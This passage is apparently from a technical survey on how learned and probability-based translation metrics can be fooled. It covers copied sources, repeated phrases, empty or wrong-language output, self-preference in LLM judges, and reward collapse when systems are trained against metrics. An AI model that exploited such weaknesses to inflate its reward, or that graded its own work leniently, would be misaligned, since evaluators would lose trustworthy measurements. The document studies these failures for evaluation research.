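In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used this decoding method to examine COMET. They drew 100 translations per sentence for about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English. In one German sentence, a musician called Green leaves his band in 1970. With COMET as the metric, the method selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." With chrF++, a version of the letter-overlap metric chrF, it selected a translation with the right year.

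To see how common such errors were, Amrhein and Sennrich compared the numbers in each selected translation with those in the source, and people's names with those in the reference. The table gives F1 in percent. The 2020 version of COMET was trained on overall scores, and the 2021 version on scores calculated from marked errors.

| Method of selection | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
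|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no metric | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET, 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| COMET, 2020, retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

The automatic check counts some correct translations as errors, such as "fifteen" for "15", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the number errors by hand. Genuine errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 COMET. Both COMET versions are regression metrics, so something other than regression must explain the gap between them, and the ratings are an obvious candidate.

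Amrhein and Sennrich then measured how much a single error lowers the score. They changed one number, name or ordinary noun in a human translation and recalculated the 2020 COMET's average score against the same 100 samples. The score fell by an average of 0.037 for a number, 0.068 for a name and 0.232 for a noun. Switching to a second human translation moved the score up or down by 0.111 on average, about three times as much as a wrong number. The penalties were larger when real references replaced the samples, but they were still smallest for numbers and largest for nouns.

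COMET does penalize wrong numbers. In an earlier WMT test, it usually scored a correct translation above the same translation with its numbers swapped, so it would pass a stress test that adds only this error. But the penalty is so small that, among 100 candidates that differ in many ways, a slightly smoother sentence with the wrong year can score highest.

Amrhein and Sennrich tried to correct this by retraining the metric. They added 61,000 copies with damaged numbers or names to about 640,000 rated translations, and lowered the copies' ratings by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations. Overall agreement with human ratings hardly changed. Only the largest reduction made the metric penalize several kinds of number and name errors more than the same errors in nouns, and it still penalized a single changed digit much less. As the last row of the table shows, the retrained metric selected fewer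 errors than before, but in every column BLEU or chrF++ selected fewer still. Adding more damaged copies didn't help.

They suspect that XLM-RoBERTa learns such similar embeddings for different numbers that later training can't fully separate them. If so, a matching metric built on XLM-RoBERTa would have the same weakness. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) offers some evidence on this from English and Greek. It tested CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, on 1,850 pairs, each with one correct and one faulty translation. CometKiwi scored the correct translation higher in 94% of all pairs, but in only 89% of those with number errors and 72% of those with wrong dates or times.

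Five models that only compare sentence embeddings by cosine similarity all did better than CometKiwi on both, with 93% to 100% on dates and times, though CometKiwi was far ahead on tense and pronouns. So embeddings can distinguish between different numbers, and CometKiwi's learned layers may give those differences too little weight. But the underlying models differ too, so the comparison can't show whether they or the learned layers explain the gap.

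### Copied, empty and foreign outputs

He and colleagues found that COMET-QE, another version without a reference, can be fooled by simply submitting the source as its own translation. On German-to-English data, the untranslated German averaged 0.126, while human translations averaged 0.114. On paragraphs from Chinese TED talks, the copy also scored higher, 0.073 to 0.062. They point out that COMET-QE uses a multilingual encoder but doesn't check which language the hypothesis is in. A copy makes COMET's |h − s| feature zero at every position, which is closer agreement with the source than any real translation can achieve.

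Adding a reference changes the result. The reference-based COMET gave the human translations 0.531 and the copied German −0.079. The copy still matches the source exactly, but the score now also depends on its distance from the English reference. Rei and colleagues note that embeddings of different languages don't align well, which should increase that distance.

This protection doesn't extend to every task. When He et al. used the reference-based COMET on news summaries, copies of the whole article scored almost as high as human-written summaries (−0.584 against −0.575). An article is in the same language as the reference summary and contains most of its content, so comparing the copy with the reference does little to expose it. COMET is also a translation metric, which may play a part.

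COMET-QE failed other tests that fit the toy example. In one, a program repeatedly replaced words with a language model's guesses, which kept the text fairly fluent while its meaning drifted from the source. Removing articles or cutting off the end of longer texts also didn't consistently lower the score. BLEURT handled repetition better, but more repetition didn't always lower its score further. When He et al. added ten copies of a translation's last four tokens, the BLEURT score fell from 0.716 to 0.666, but with thirty copies it was 0.689.

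Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET-22, which uses a reference, scores most worthless outputs well below real translations. In four translation directions, a real system's translations averaged 0.80 to 0.86, empty outputs 0.34 to 0.39, and fluent but unrelated sentences 0.33 to 0.43. An empty output scored higher than the real translation in at most 0.3% of cases. An empty output should always get the lowest possible score, but its score varied with the source. COMET seems to have learned that some sentences are harder to translate than others, and this affects the score even when the output is empty.

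Output in the wrong language is a more practical concern, because multilingual systems sometimes produce it by accident. For English to Ukrainian, correct output averaged 0.832, Russian output 0.807 and Chinese output 0.540. A system that always answered in Russian would score only 0.025 lower, little more than the 0.017 that Lavie and colleagues consider a dependable difference between two systems.

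### What xCOMET and MetricX changed

Two families of regression metrics have largely replaced BLEURT and the early COMET models. One is *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023), which predicts a rating as COMET does and also labels each token of the hypothesis as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. Its training loss is a weighted sum of the squared error on the rating and the error on these labels. The larger version has 10.7 billion parameters.

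To score a translation, xCOMET makes three predictions: one from the source alone, one from the reference alone and one from both. It also calculates a fourth score from the labelled errors. Minor errors cost 1 point, major ones 5 and critical ones 10, and the score is (25 − points) / 25, or 0 if the points exceed 25. The final score is

1/9 × source + 1/3 × reference + 1/3 × both + 2/9 × labelled errors

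The labels therefore show users where xCOMET has detected a problem but have limited influence on the score. Even if they add up to 25 points or more, the other three parts can still bring the score to 7/9, or 0.78.

Google's *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) joined the source, hypothesis and reference into one text and trained mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, to predict a single penalty from 0 to 25, again with mean squared error as the loss. Some training examples lacked the source or the reference, so the model can work with or without either and can learn to rely less on a poor reference. The next version, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), replaced mT5 with Gemma 3.

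The training data for both metrics also included synthetic bad translations, the remedy that worked in the toy example. For MetricX-24, these included empty outputs and random words, each with a penalty of 25, and translations with the end missing. The table shows the percentage of translation pairs that the hybrid MetricX-24 ranked correctly with and without these examples in its training data.

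| Test | Without synthetic examples | With synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | 51.4 | 94.1 |
| Random words | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Fluent but unrelated sentence | 81.0 | 99.1 |
| Part of the translation missing | 68.8 | 96.3 |
| Final punctuation missing | 83.7 | 85.0 |
| Copy of the reference | 76.0 | 79.9 |

Juraska and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large gains are convincing. Before the repair, the metric ranked empty outputs below real translations only about half the time. It had trouble with fluent nonsense but not with random words, as the toy example would suggest.

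The last row shows another effect of the formula's freedom. BERTScore gives a copy of the reference the highest score by construction, but MetricX has to learn to do so, and training on ratings alone doesn't reliably achieve this. The freedom also has an advantage. Juraska et al. point out that a system's translation is sometimes better than the reference, and a regression metric can score it higher.

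### Tests of the newer metrics

Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that xCOMET had largely overcome COMET's weakness on numbers and names. They introduced errors into English translations that xCOMET had marked as error-free, then checked whether it flagged any. Depending on the model size and source language, it missed at most 3.2% of swapped numbers and between 3.7% and 9.8% of swapped names. In the Chinese-to-English data, such errors typically lowered the larger model's score by around 20 points out of 100. The larger model also scored more than 90% of fully invented German-to-English translations below 10.

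In that last test, the source-only prediction was slightly better than the full score, which also uses the reference, at ranking invented translations below other faulty ones (0.902 against 0.890, where guessing gives 0.5). Guerreiro et al. suggest that an invented translation can share some words with the reference, which raises its score. References still dominate xCOMET's scores in general. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation*, its average score fell from 0.846 to 0.438 with a wrong source and to 0.236 with a wrong reference.

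Later results on names are less encouraging. *REBEAL* (2026) corrupted translations in seven ways and counted how often the damaged version still got the better score. This happened in 8% of cases for the larger xCOMET and 7% for MetricX-24, compared with 15% for both BERTScore and chrF. The two regression metrics failed more often on swapped names (27% and 23%) and on output in the wrong language (12% and 14%). Overlap metrics easily catch output in the wrong language, but they did even worse than the regression metrics on names. Guerreiro and colleagues' results may differ because they tested only English output, or because they used a different measure, since xCOMET can label an error correctly while its other predictions keep the score up.

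Synthetic training data seems to help mainly with the errors it contains. Guerreiro et al. added unrelated sentences and repeated phrases to xCOMET's training data as examples of bad translations. They don't mention adding empty outputs or copies of the source, and *Remedy-R* (2025), which presents a rival metric based on written reasoning, reports that xCOMET gave empty translations 73.8% and copied sources 82.0%. The formula may contribute to the score for empty translations, because they have no words to label as wrong and the error part would add its full 2/9.

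Even realistic errors can raise a score. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) examined translations of social media posts, where a literal rendering often misses a joke or a cultural reference. As errors became more severe, xCOMET's average score rose from 0.568 to 0.743 and CometKiwi's from 0.532 to 0.569. The paper attributes this to literal translations, which stay close to the source wording, and to training data from more general text. The training data can't be the whole explanation, because BERTScore, which isn't trained on ratings, also rose by 8.6%. But xCOMET rose by much more, 30.8%, so its training may have made a shared weakness worse.

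## How generation-probability metrics score a text, and what fools them

Generation-probability metrics score a text by the probability a generative model gives it. Because the model already provides this probability, the metrics are easy to build and need neither BERTScore's matching rule nor the human ratings used to train BLEURT and COMET. However, the score depends on how predictable a text is, and some very bad texts are highly predictable.

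### PRISM

Thompson and Post introduced PRISM ("probability is the metric") in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (2020), a year before BARTScore. They trained a translation model on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages, then used it to "translate" from a language into itself, such as Czech into Czech. The model had no training on this task, and its most probable output is close to a copy of the input. Thompson and Post wanted this because they consider a copy of the reference the best possible translation.

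PRISM doesn't generate a paraphrase. It gives the model the reference as input, goes through the hypothesis token by token, and looks up the probability of each token given the reference and the tokens before it. For an input x and a scored text y with m tokens, Thompson and Post define a total G and an average H:

G(y|x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), x)

H(y|x) = G(y|x) / m

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so neither number can exceed 0. The table shows their example for the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid." The last column comes from LASER, a model that turns each sentence into a single embedding.

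| Hypothesis | Average log-probability | Sentence BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | −0.13 | 100.0 | 1.000 |
| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | −0.57 | 41.1 | 0.918 |
| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | −1.06 | 78.3 | 0.957 |
| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | −1.43 | 35.5 | 0.989 |

PRISM scores the good paraphrase above the sentence with the wrong city, while BLEU and the embeddings do the opposite. PRISM gives the token "Berlin" a probability of about 1 in 31,000, which is a log-probability of −10.34, and no other token in that sentence has a log-probability below −0.26. A single wrong word can therefore lower the score a lot, but the effect shrinks in longer texts because the score is an average over tokens. "Berlin" lowers the average by 0.93 in this sentence of 11 tokens, and would lower it by only 0.09 in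 a passage of 110.

With a reference, PRISM's score is the mean of H(hypothesis|reference) and H(reference|hypothesis). Thompson and Post added the second term because the model penalised missing content less than extra content. Without a reference, the score is H(hypothesis|source). They chose averages over totals because averages agreed slightly better with human ratings on their development data. On the 2019 WMT data, PRISM matched or beat every earlier metric on single segments, except for translation from English into Gujarati, a language missing from its training data. It could also rank systems that translated much better than its own model.

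### BARTScore and its four directions

Yuan and colleagues replaced PRISM's purpose-built translation model with BART, a publicly available model that had learned to restore damaged text. Their general formula gives each token a weight w_t:

BARTScore = Σ_t w_t log p(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), x)

The BARTScore paper tested giving rare words more weight and ignoring very common ones, but nothing worked better than equal weights. In practice, BARTScore averages over the tokens, as PRISM does, so each of the m tokens has a weight of 1/m.

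Users choose which text to condition on and which to score, depending on what they want to measure:

| Direction | Name | What it should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Source to hypothesis | Faithfulness | Whether the hypothesis is true to the source; also its fluency and coherence |
| Reference to hypothesis | Precision | Whether the reference supports what the hypothesis contains |
| Hypothesis to reference | Recall | How much of the reference's content the hypothesis covers |
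| Average of precision and recall | F score | Overall agreement in meaning |

The F score is the arithmetic mean of precision and recall, not the harmonic mean used in BERTScore's F1, so a gain in precision can offset an equal loss in recall.

PRISM treats the two texts as paraphrases, which suits a translation and its reference but not an article and its much shorter summary. BARTScore can handle both because users can train BART further for each task. BARTScore-cnn uses a publicly available BART model already trained on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. Yuan and colleagues trained that model further on paraphrases to make BARTScore-para.

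BARTScore was appealing because it used the whole pre-trained model and needed no human ratings, yet still led in 16 of 22 test settings. In one of these, the task was to pick the accurate one of two summary sentences, and BARTScore-cnn was right 83.6% of the time, close to people's 83.9%.

In translation, BARTScore's success depended on the extra training. Plain BARTScore had an average correlation of 0.281 with human judgments on the 2019 data, below BERTScore's 0.317 and PRISM's 0.326. BARTScore-para reached 0.331, and adding the phrase "such as" to the translated text raised this to 0.337, just short of COMET's 0.339. Yuan and colleagues had found the phrase by trying 34 candidates on the previous year's data. The phrase helped mostly in German-to-English translation, and it has no obvious connection with translation quality.

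### Predictable text and good text

Good translations are usually fairly probable given the source, but so are some texts that translate it badly. This hardly matters when the systems being compared are all trying to translate, because clumsy and wrong translations tend to contain surprising words. Thompson and Post found that even a plain language model, which sees only the hypothesis, agreed with human judgments better than sentence-level BLEU did in 7 of 10 language pairs with a target language other than English.

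A token can be predictable because of the input x or because of the tokens before it in y, and both raise the score in the same way. When y is the hypothesis, a system can therefore raise its score with little help from the source or reference. It can make each word easy to predict from the words before it, most simply by repeating a phrase.

Because the score is an average, repetition can raise it. Suppose the ten tokens of a translation have an average log-probability of −2.0, for a total of −20. The system then adds forty tokens that repeat the last phrase, and they are so predictable that the model assigns each a log-probability of −0.1. The total falls to −24, but the average rises to −24/50 = −0.48. Any addition raises the average if its tokens are more predictable, on average, than those already there.

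Using the total would remove this incentive, since an extra token can never raise it. But the total favors short texts. If the system cut the original translation to five tokens, the total would rise from −20 to about −10. The marker that ends a text also counts as a token, so an unexpected early stop lowers the total, but only through that one token.

Neither problem arises in the hypothesis-to-reference direction, where the scored text is the reference. The reference is the same for every hypothesis, so the total and the average rank hypotheses in the same order. A system can change only the context in which the model predicts the reference.

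### Repeated phrases and copied articles

BARTScore did much worse than BLEURT when He and colleagues added copies of a text's last four tokens. On German-to-English translations, the F score of BARTScore-cnn rose from −2.168 to −1.889 with 10 copies, −1.721 with 20 and −1.652 with 30. They also tested whether BARTScore would give a good score to a copy of the whole article used as its summary. The table shows how BARTScore-cnn scored both kinds of bad summary in each direction.

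| Direction | Human-written summary | With 30 repetitions | Copy of the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to hypothesis | −1.376 | −1.091 | −0.368 |
| Reference to hypothesis | −2.718 | −1.451 | −3.022 |
| Hypothesis to reference | −3.249 | −3.252 | −2.834 |
| Average of the last two | −2.984 | −2.351 | −2.928 |

Repetition raised the reference-to-hypothesis score (precision) by 1.267 but changed the hypothesis-to-reference score by only 0.003. The extra copies contain nothing that would help the model predict the reference, and their own probabilities don't count toward the hypothesis-to-reference score. The F score rose by 0.633, half the gain in precision, because it is the average of the two scores.

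The real numbers resemble those in the example. Judging by their total and average scores, the human-written summaries had about 60 tokens, so the 120 repeated tokens had an average log-probability of roughly −0.8 in the reference-to-hypothesis direction, compared with −2.7 for the original ones. He and colleagues also plotted GPT-2's predictions for a text that repeated the words "hard to miss". The first repetition was only slightly more probable than the original phrase, but later ones became increasingly probable.

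A test with too few copies can miss the problem. Ten copies lowered the source-to-hypothesis score from −1.376 to −1.486, as they should, but twenty raised it to −1.224, which is better than the undamaged summary's score.

Training data also made a large difference. On translations, thirty repetitions raised BARTScore-cnn's F score by 0.516 but BARTScore-para's by only 0.029. He and colleagues don't list PRISM among the metrics that failed the repetition test, although it averages log-probabilities in the same way. The formula allows the exploit, but its effect depends on how much probability the underlying model assigns to the repeated words.

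Copying the article works best in the source-to-hypothesis direction. With the article as input, tokens in the copy had a typical probability of about 69%, compared with 25% for tokens in the human-written summary. Reference summaries in this dataset reuse much of the article's wording, so training on them may have taught BART to expect copying. After a few copied words, the article's next word is also easy to predict.

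When He and colleagues used totals for this direction, the result reversed. The human-written summary scored −82.95 and the copy scored lower, at −166.25, because the copy had far more tokens. They don't consider totals a good solution because they would favour summaries that are too short. They suggest checking that a summary has a reasonable length and comparing it with the source to catch copies.

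The hypothesis-to-reference score is hard to inflate by repeating text, but copying the source article can raise it. The article contains most of what its summary says, so conditioning on the article helps the model predict the reference. Copying also raises BERTScore's recall, but it lowered precision enough to reduce F1. BARTScore's precision fell less than its recall rose, so the copied article's F score was slightly higher than the human-written summary's.

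Yuan and colleagues noticed a milder problem with copying when they compared BARTScore's ranking of 24 summarisers with a human ranking. BARTScore was worse at judging systems that select whole sentences from the article than systems that write their own. The researchers expected this to matter less as more developers adopted the second kind.

### What the hypothesis-to-reference direction misses

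This direction also penalised truncation most reliably. As He and colleagues cut more from the ends of summaries, its BARTScore-para score fell, while scores in the other two directions did not reliably fall. A truncated summary gives the model less information for predicting the reference, but the summary's remaining tokens can still be predictable.

Its weakness is that it never scores the hypothesis's own wording, so a clumsy text can still score well if it contains the facts that make the reference easy to predict. In He and colleagues' tests, it failed to penalise several fluency errors, including some involving missing prepositions and other common words. BARTScore-para also failed to penalise summaries with their sentences in the wrong order.

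BARTScore's average can also be too strict about synonyms. *RLPR* (2025) trains language models to reason, using the probability of a known correct answer as the reward. It found the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which ranks texts in the same order as BARTScore's average, too sensitive to small variations such as synonyms. Suppose a reference has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.9 and one unexpected synonym 0.0001. The geometric mean is 0.36, while the ordinary mean is 0.81. *RLPR* therefore averages the probabilities themselves, which limits how much one token can lower the score but would also reduce the penalty for a wrong name or number in the scored text.

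### Strings of common phrases

He et al. also built nonsense out of the most frequent four-word sequences in Wikipedia articles, such as "in the middle of" and "the top of the". They joined randomly chosen sequences into 256-token texts and scored them by perplexity under GPT-2. Perplexity is e to the power −H, so a lower value means a more predictable text.

Human-written paragraphs had a perplexity of 25.6 under GPT-2. Nonsense made from the ten most frequent sequences had a perplexity of 4.5, which rose to 11.6 with the top fifty and 18.2 with the top hundred, so all three kinds were more predictable than real writing. The end of each sequence was especially easy to predict. For example, "in the middle" is nearly always followed by "of". Three-word sequences were less effective, and nonsense made from the top hundred had a perplexity of 27.4, slightly worse than the human text.

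The same method did not fool any of the translation or summarisation metrics. He et al. suggest that random phrases fit the source or reference too poorly. Conditioning on another text therefore gives some protection, at least when the whole hypothesis is nonsense. In the repetition test, the hypothesis began with a complete, good translation or summary, and the repeated words only had to fit what came before them.

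### A preference for the metric's own model

A system can also get an inflated score without producing strange text. Text generators usually produce words to which their own model assigns high probability, so a metric that uses the same model will also assign them high probability.

To measure this effect, He and colleagues trained two sizes of BART and two of T5, another language model, to summarise news. They then used each model to score all four models' summaries in the source-to-hypothesis direction. Each column of the table shows the scores from one model.

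| Author of the summaries | Scored by BART-base | Scored by BART-large | Scored by T5-small | Scored by T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | **−0.270** | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 |
| BART-large | −0.361 | **−0.278** | −0.397 | −0.344 |
| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | **−0.227** | −0.331 |
| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | **−0.226** |

Every model gave its own summaries the highest score, even T5-small, whose summaries ranked last on BARTScore-para's reference-to-hypothesis score. The bias was weaker in the reference-to-hypothesis direction, presumably because the reference limits which words are probable.

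Plain perplexity has the same bias. GPT-2 small gave a perplexity of 21.1 to text from its own fine-tuned version and about 24.4 to text from the medium and large versions. OPT-2.7b, a larger model from a different family, ranked the three in the opposite order, with the large version best at 17.2 and the small one worst at 24.2.

Yuan and colleagues saw the close link between metrics and generators as an advantage, because a better summariser could also serve as a better metric. The results of He and colleagues suggest that such a metric would favour systems built on the same model. They advise against using the same model to generate and score text, and against using a metric built on one type of model to compare systems built on different types. A developer who trains a system on such a metric could raise the system's score by making its style more like that of the metric's model, even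 if the quality stays the same.

### Whether LLM judges share this preference

A text's probability may influence an LLM judge's ratings, even though the judge writes its score as text instead of calculating it from probabilities. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), which compares feedback from people and language models, cites research showing that LLM judges give higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, whoever wrote it. Using a different model from the one that wrote the text as the judge may not remove this bias, because models with similar training data assign high probability to each other's text.

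Perplexity seems to explain only part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a judge choose between answers in different languages and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between its preferences and the difference in perplexity, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also favoured English over Chinese answers when the difference in perplexity was the same.

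Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for self-preference on tasks where answers can be checked automatically. They asked 12 language models whether computer programs written by the same 12 models would pass certain tests. For tests that a program failed, they compared how often judges wrongly said it passed when the program was their own and when it came from an unrelated model. Most judges were more lenient with their own programs, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this error on its own. On a second benchmark, which tests whether models follow instructions, the differences were much smaller and only two were statistically significant.

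A judge may pass its own wrong answer simply because it finds the question hard. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6% of being the better one, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave comparable answers from other models. About half of the cases of self-preference reported in the earlier experiments they repeated were no longer statistically significant.

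Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains after they control for difficulty and the judge's general accuracy. Some self-preference therefore seems real, but its size varies greatly between models and tasks. The evidence is clearer for generation-probability metrics, where the score directly measures the model's preference for its own words.

### Probability as a training reward

Researchers have recently used similar formulas to train language models to reason. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on a model's confidence in its own output, which can be computed without knowing the correct answers. One is the average log-probability of the output given the prompt, which is BARTScore's source-to-hypothesis formula with the same model generating and scoring the text. Another is the product of the token probabilities,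 which ranks outputs in the same order as their total log-probability.

He, Zuo and colleagues found that multiplying led to very short outputs and averaging led to repetition, as expected from the arithmetic. With every confidence-based reward they tried, performance first improved and later collapsed. They argue that such training only strengthens the model's existing preferences, which helps when its confident answers are right and harms it when they are wrong.

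The two failures can also occur together. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models to solve programming problems using several measures of confidence as rewards. Between steps 10 and 100 of training, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to 731–1,049, while the repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to 0.017–0.030. With GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method used for comparison, responses still had about 5,300 tokens and a repetition ratio of 0.002.

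Rewards based on a reference have worked better. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) had models write out their reasoning, then rewarded them according to the log-probability of the known correct answer given that reasoning. This resembles the hypothesis-to-reference direction, with the reasoning in place of the hypothesis. A small Llama model trained this way solved 43.3% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 42.7% when rewarded for correct answers. Using the average log-probability instead of the total gave 43.7%. The small effect of averaging is unsurprising, since the length of the correct answer doesn't depend on the reasoning and averaging only changes how much weight each problem gets.

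On long mathematical proofs, the same reward shrank the Llama model's reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, and the model predicted the proofs no better than one trained directly on them without reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher probability for the correct answer, which may have pushed the model towards brevity. A penalty for short outputs kept the reasoning longer, but the model then performed worse.

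In these experiments, unlike in training on BARTScore, the model being trained also computes the reward, so the scorer changes during training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' method directly trains it to predict the correct answers. BARTScore's model stays fixed, so a translation system trained on it can raise its reward only by changing its translations.

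## What happened when translation systems were trained against each metric

Researchers found most of the exploits described so far by editing texts or searching for bad ones, but training a translation system on a metric can also expose them. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the same systems separately on BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, which like COMET is a regression metric built on XLM-RoBERTa. This is the main direct comparison of the three paradigms as training signals. Some of the systems ended up producing the same worthless sentence for hundreds of different sources.

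### Minimum risk training

Developers normally train a translation system by raising the probability it assigns to each token of a human translation. No metric plays a part in this likelihood training. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, added a second stage in which the system generates several translations of a source, a metric scores them, and training shifts probability towards those with better scores. The quantity to minimise is the risk, or expected loss:

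R(θ) = Σ_(x,y) Σ_ŷ P(ŷ | x; θ) × Δ(ŷ, y)

Here x is a source, y its reference, ŷ a possible translation and θ the system's weights. P is the probability the system gives to ŷ, and Δ is the loss, usually the negative metric score. The method needs only the metric's value, not its derivative, so it works for BLEU as well as for a neural metric.

Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidate translations and four possible versions of a system:

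| Candidate | Loss | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Second | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Third | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Risk** | | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

Version 4 has the lowest risk because it puts most of its probability on the candidate with the best score.

Nobody can list every possible translation of a sentence, so in practice the sum covers a small set S of candidates, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1:

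Q(ŷ | x) = P(ŷ | x)^α / Σ_(y′ in S) P(y′ | x)^α

The constant α controls how strongly Q favours the most probable candidates. Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 candidates at random and added the reference to the set. Edunov, Ott and colleagues left the reference out in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) because including it could destabilise training. With the reference included, the system learned to give a low probability to nearly everything while keeping the reference slightly ahead.

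Differentiating the risk over S shows what each training step does. If candidate i has a metric score m_i, and m̄ is the average score of the candidates weighted by Q, the step pushes the candidate's log-probability by an amount proportional to

Q_i × (m_i − m̄)

Suppose three candidates have Q values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and metric scores of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78. The average weighted by Q is 0.728, so the pushes are −0.014, +0.004 and +0.010. The third candidate gains the most, although it was the least probable. It would gain just as much if all three were mistranslations, because only the differences between their scores matter.

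Researchers have disagreed about whether the metric matters much in this kind of training. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) proved that minimum risk training with a small candidate set doesn't strictly minimise the expected loss. They also found that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of tokens that were already probable, even when every output gets the same reward. In their simulations, the best token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it started as the second most probable.

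Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in which the reward clearly mattered. When they adapted a system to a new kind of text, minimum risk training with BLEU as the reward raised its BLEU score from 20.35 to 27.08. A constant reward left the score at 20.35. On text like the original training data, minimum risk training raised BLEU only from 34.12 to 34.68, which may be why Choshen and colleagues saw so little effect.

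Yan and colleagues' results also suggest that the reward matters, since training the same starting system on different metrics changed it in very different ways. But the simulations give a reason for caution, because a metric may have exploits that training never reaches if the system never generates anything close to them.

### The design of the comparison

Yan and colleagues trained a base-size Transformer, with six encoder and six decoder layers, for each of six translation directions: English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish. The training sets ranged from 1.3 million to 4.3 million sentence pairs. After likelihood training, BLEU scores ranged from 28.4 (English to German) to 45.4 (Chinese to English). They then applied minimum risk training to these systems, using beam search to generate twelve candidate translations per source sentence.

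They used UniTE in two forms, one that compares the hypothesis with the reference alone and one that also uses the source. That makes seven rewards and 42 combinations of reward and translation direction. For BARTScore, when translating into English, they used the F score of BARTScore-cnn, which averages the scores for generating the hypothesis from the reference and the reference from the hypothesis. When translating out of English, they used the probability of the hypothesis given the source under a multilingual BART, which doesn't need a reference.

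In each run, Yan and colleagues took the system at the step where the metric used for training peaked, and measured how much every metric had changed since before minimum risk training. If that metric had risen while the others had fallen sharply, they concluded that training had collapsed. They then read the translations to find out what had gone wrong.

### Which metrics collapsed

Each cell in the table gives two percentage changes, first in the metric used for training and then in BLEU. Bold marks the runs that collapsed.

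| Trained on | English–German | German–English | English–Chinese | Chinese–English | English–Finnish | Finnish–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | +1.0 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| BERTScore | +0.7 / +0.7 | +0.1 / 0 | +0.9 / +0.3 | +0.8 / +0.4 | +0.4 / −0.7 | +0.1 / −1.8 |
| BARTScore | **+92.2 / −100** | **+39.0 / −99.7** | **+88.9 / −100** | **+37.3 / −98.0** | **+83.1 / −100** | +1.2 / −7.9 |
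| BLEURT | **+15.0 / −100** | +0.4 / −1.3 | **+29.0 / −96.8** | +1.7 / −7.0 | +2.2 / −51.2 | +0.3 / −3.7 |
| COMET | +13.4 / −14.8 | +7.4 / −5.1 | +7.0 / −5.9 | +16.5 / −7.0 | +2.0 / −12.2 | +1.5 / −2.6 |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1 / −31.7 | +8.5 / −16.6 | +9.6 / −10.5 | +26.8 / −12.1 | +3.0 / −14.6 | +2.4 / −10.5 |
| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7 / −39.1 | +8.0 / −9.6 | +11.3 / −12.6 | +27.3 / −8.8 | +3.1 / −19.5 | +2.0 / −6.3 |

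Percentage gains aren't comparable across metrics, because they depend on where each metric's zero is. BARTScore has a maximum of 0, so a rise of 92% means the score moved 92% of the way to the maximum, for example from −2.0 to −0.16.

Training on BARTScore collapsed in every direction except Finnish to English. Training on BLEURT collapsed for English to German and English to Chinese. It also cut BLEU from 28.7 to 14.0 for English to Finnish, but did little harm when the target language was English. Training on BERTScore, COMET or UniTE did not collapse in any direction, although the systems trained on COMET and UniTE lost BLEU in all six.

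### The hotel review

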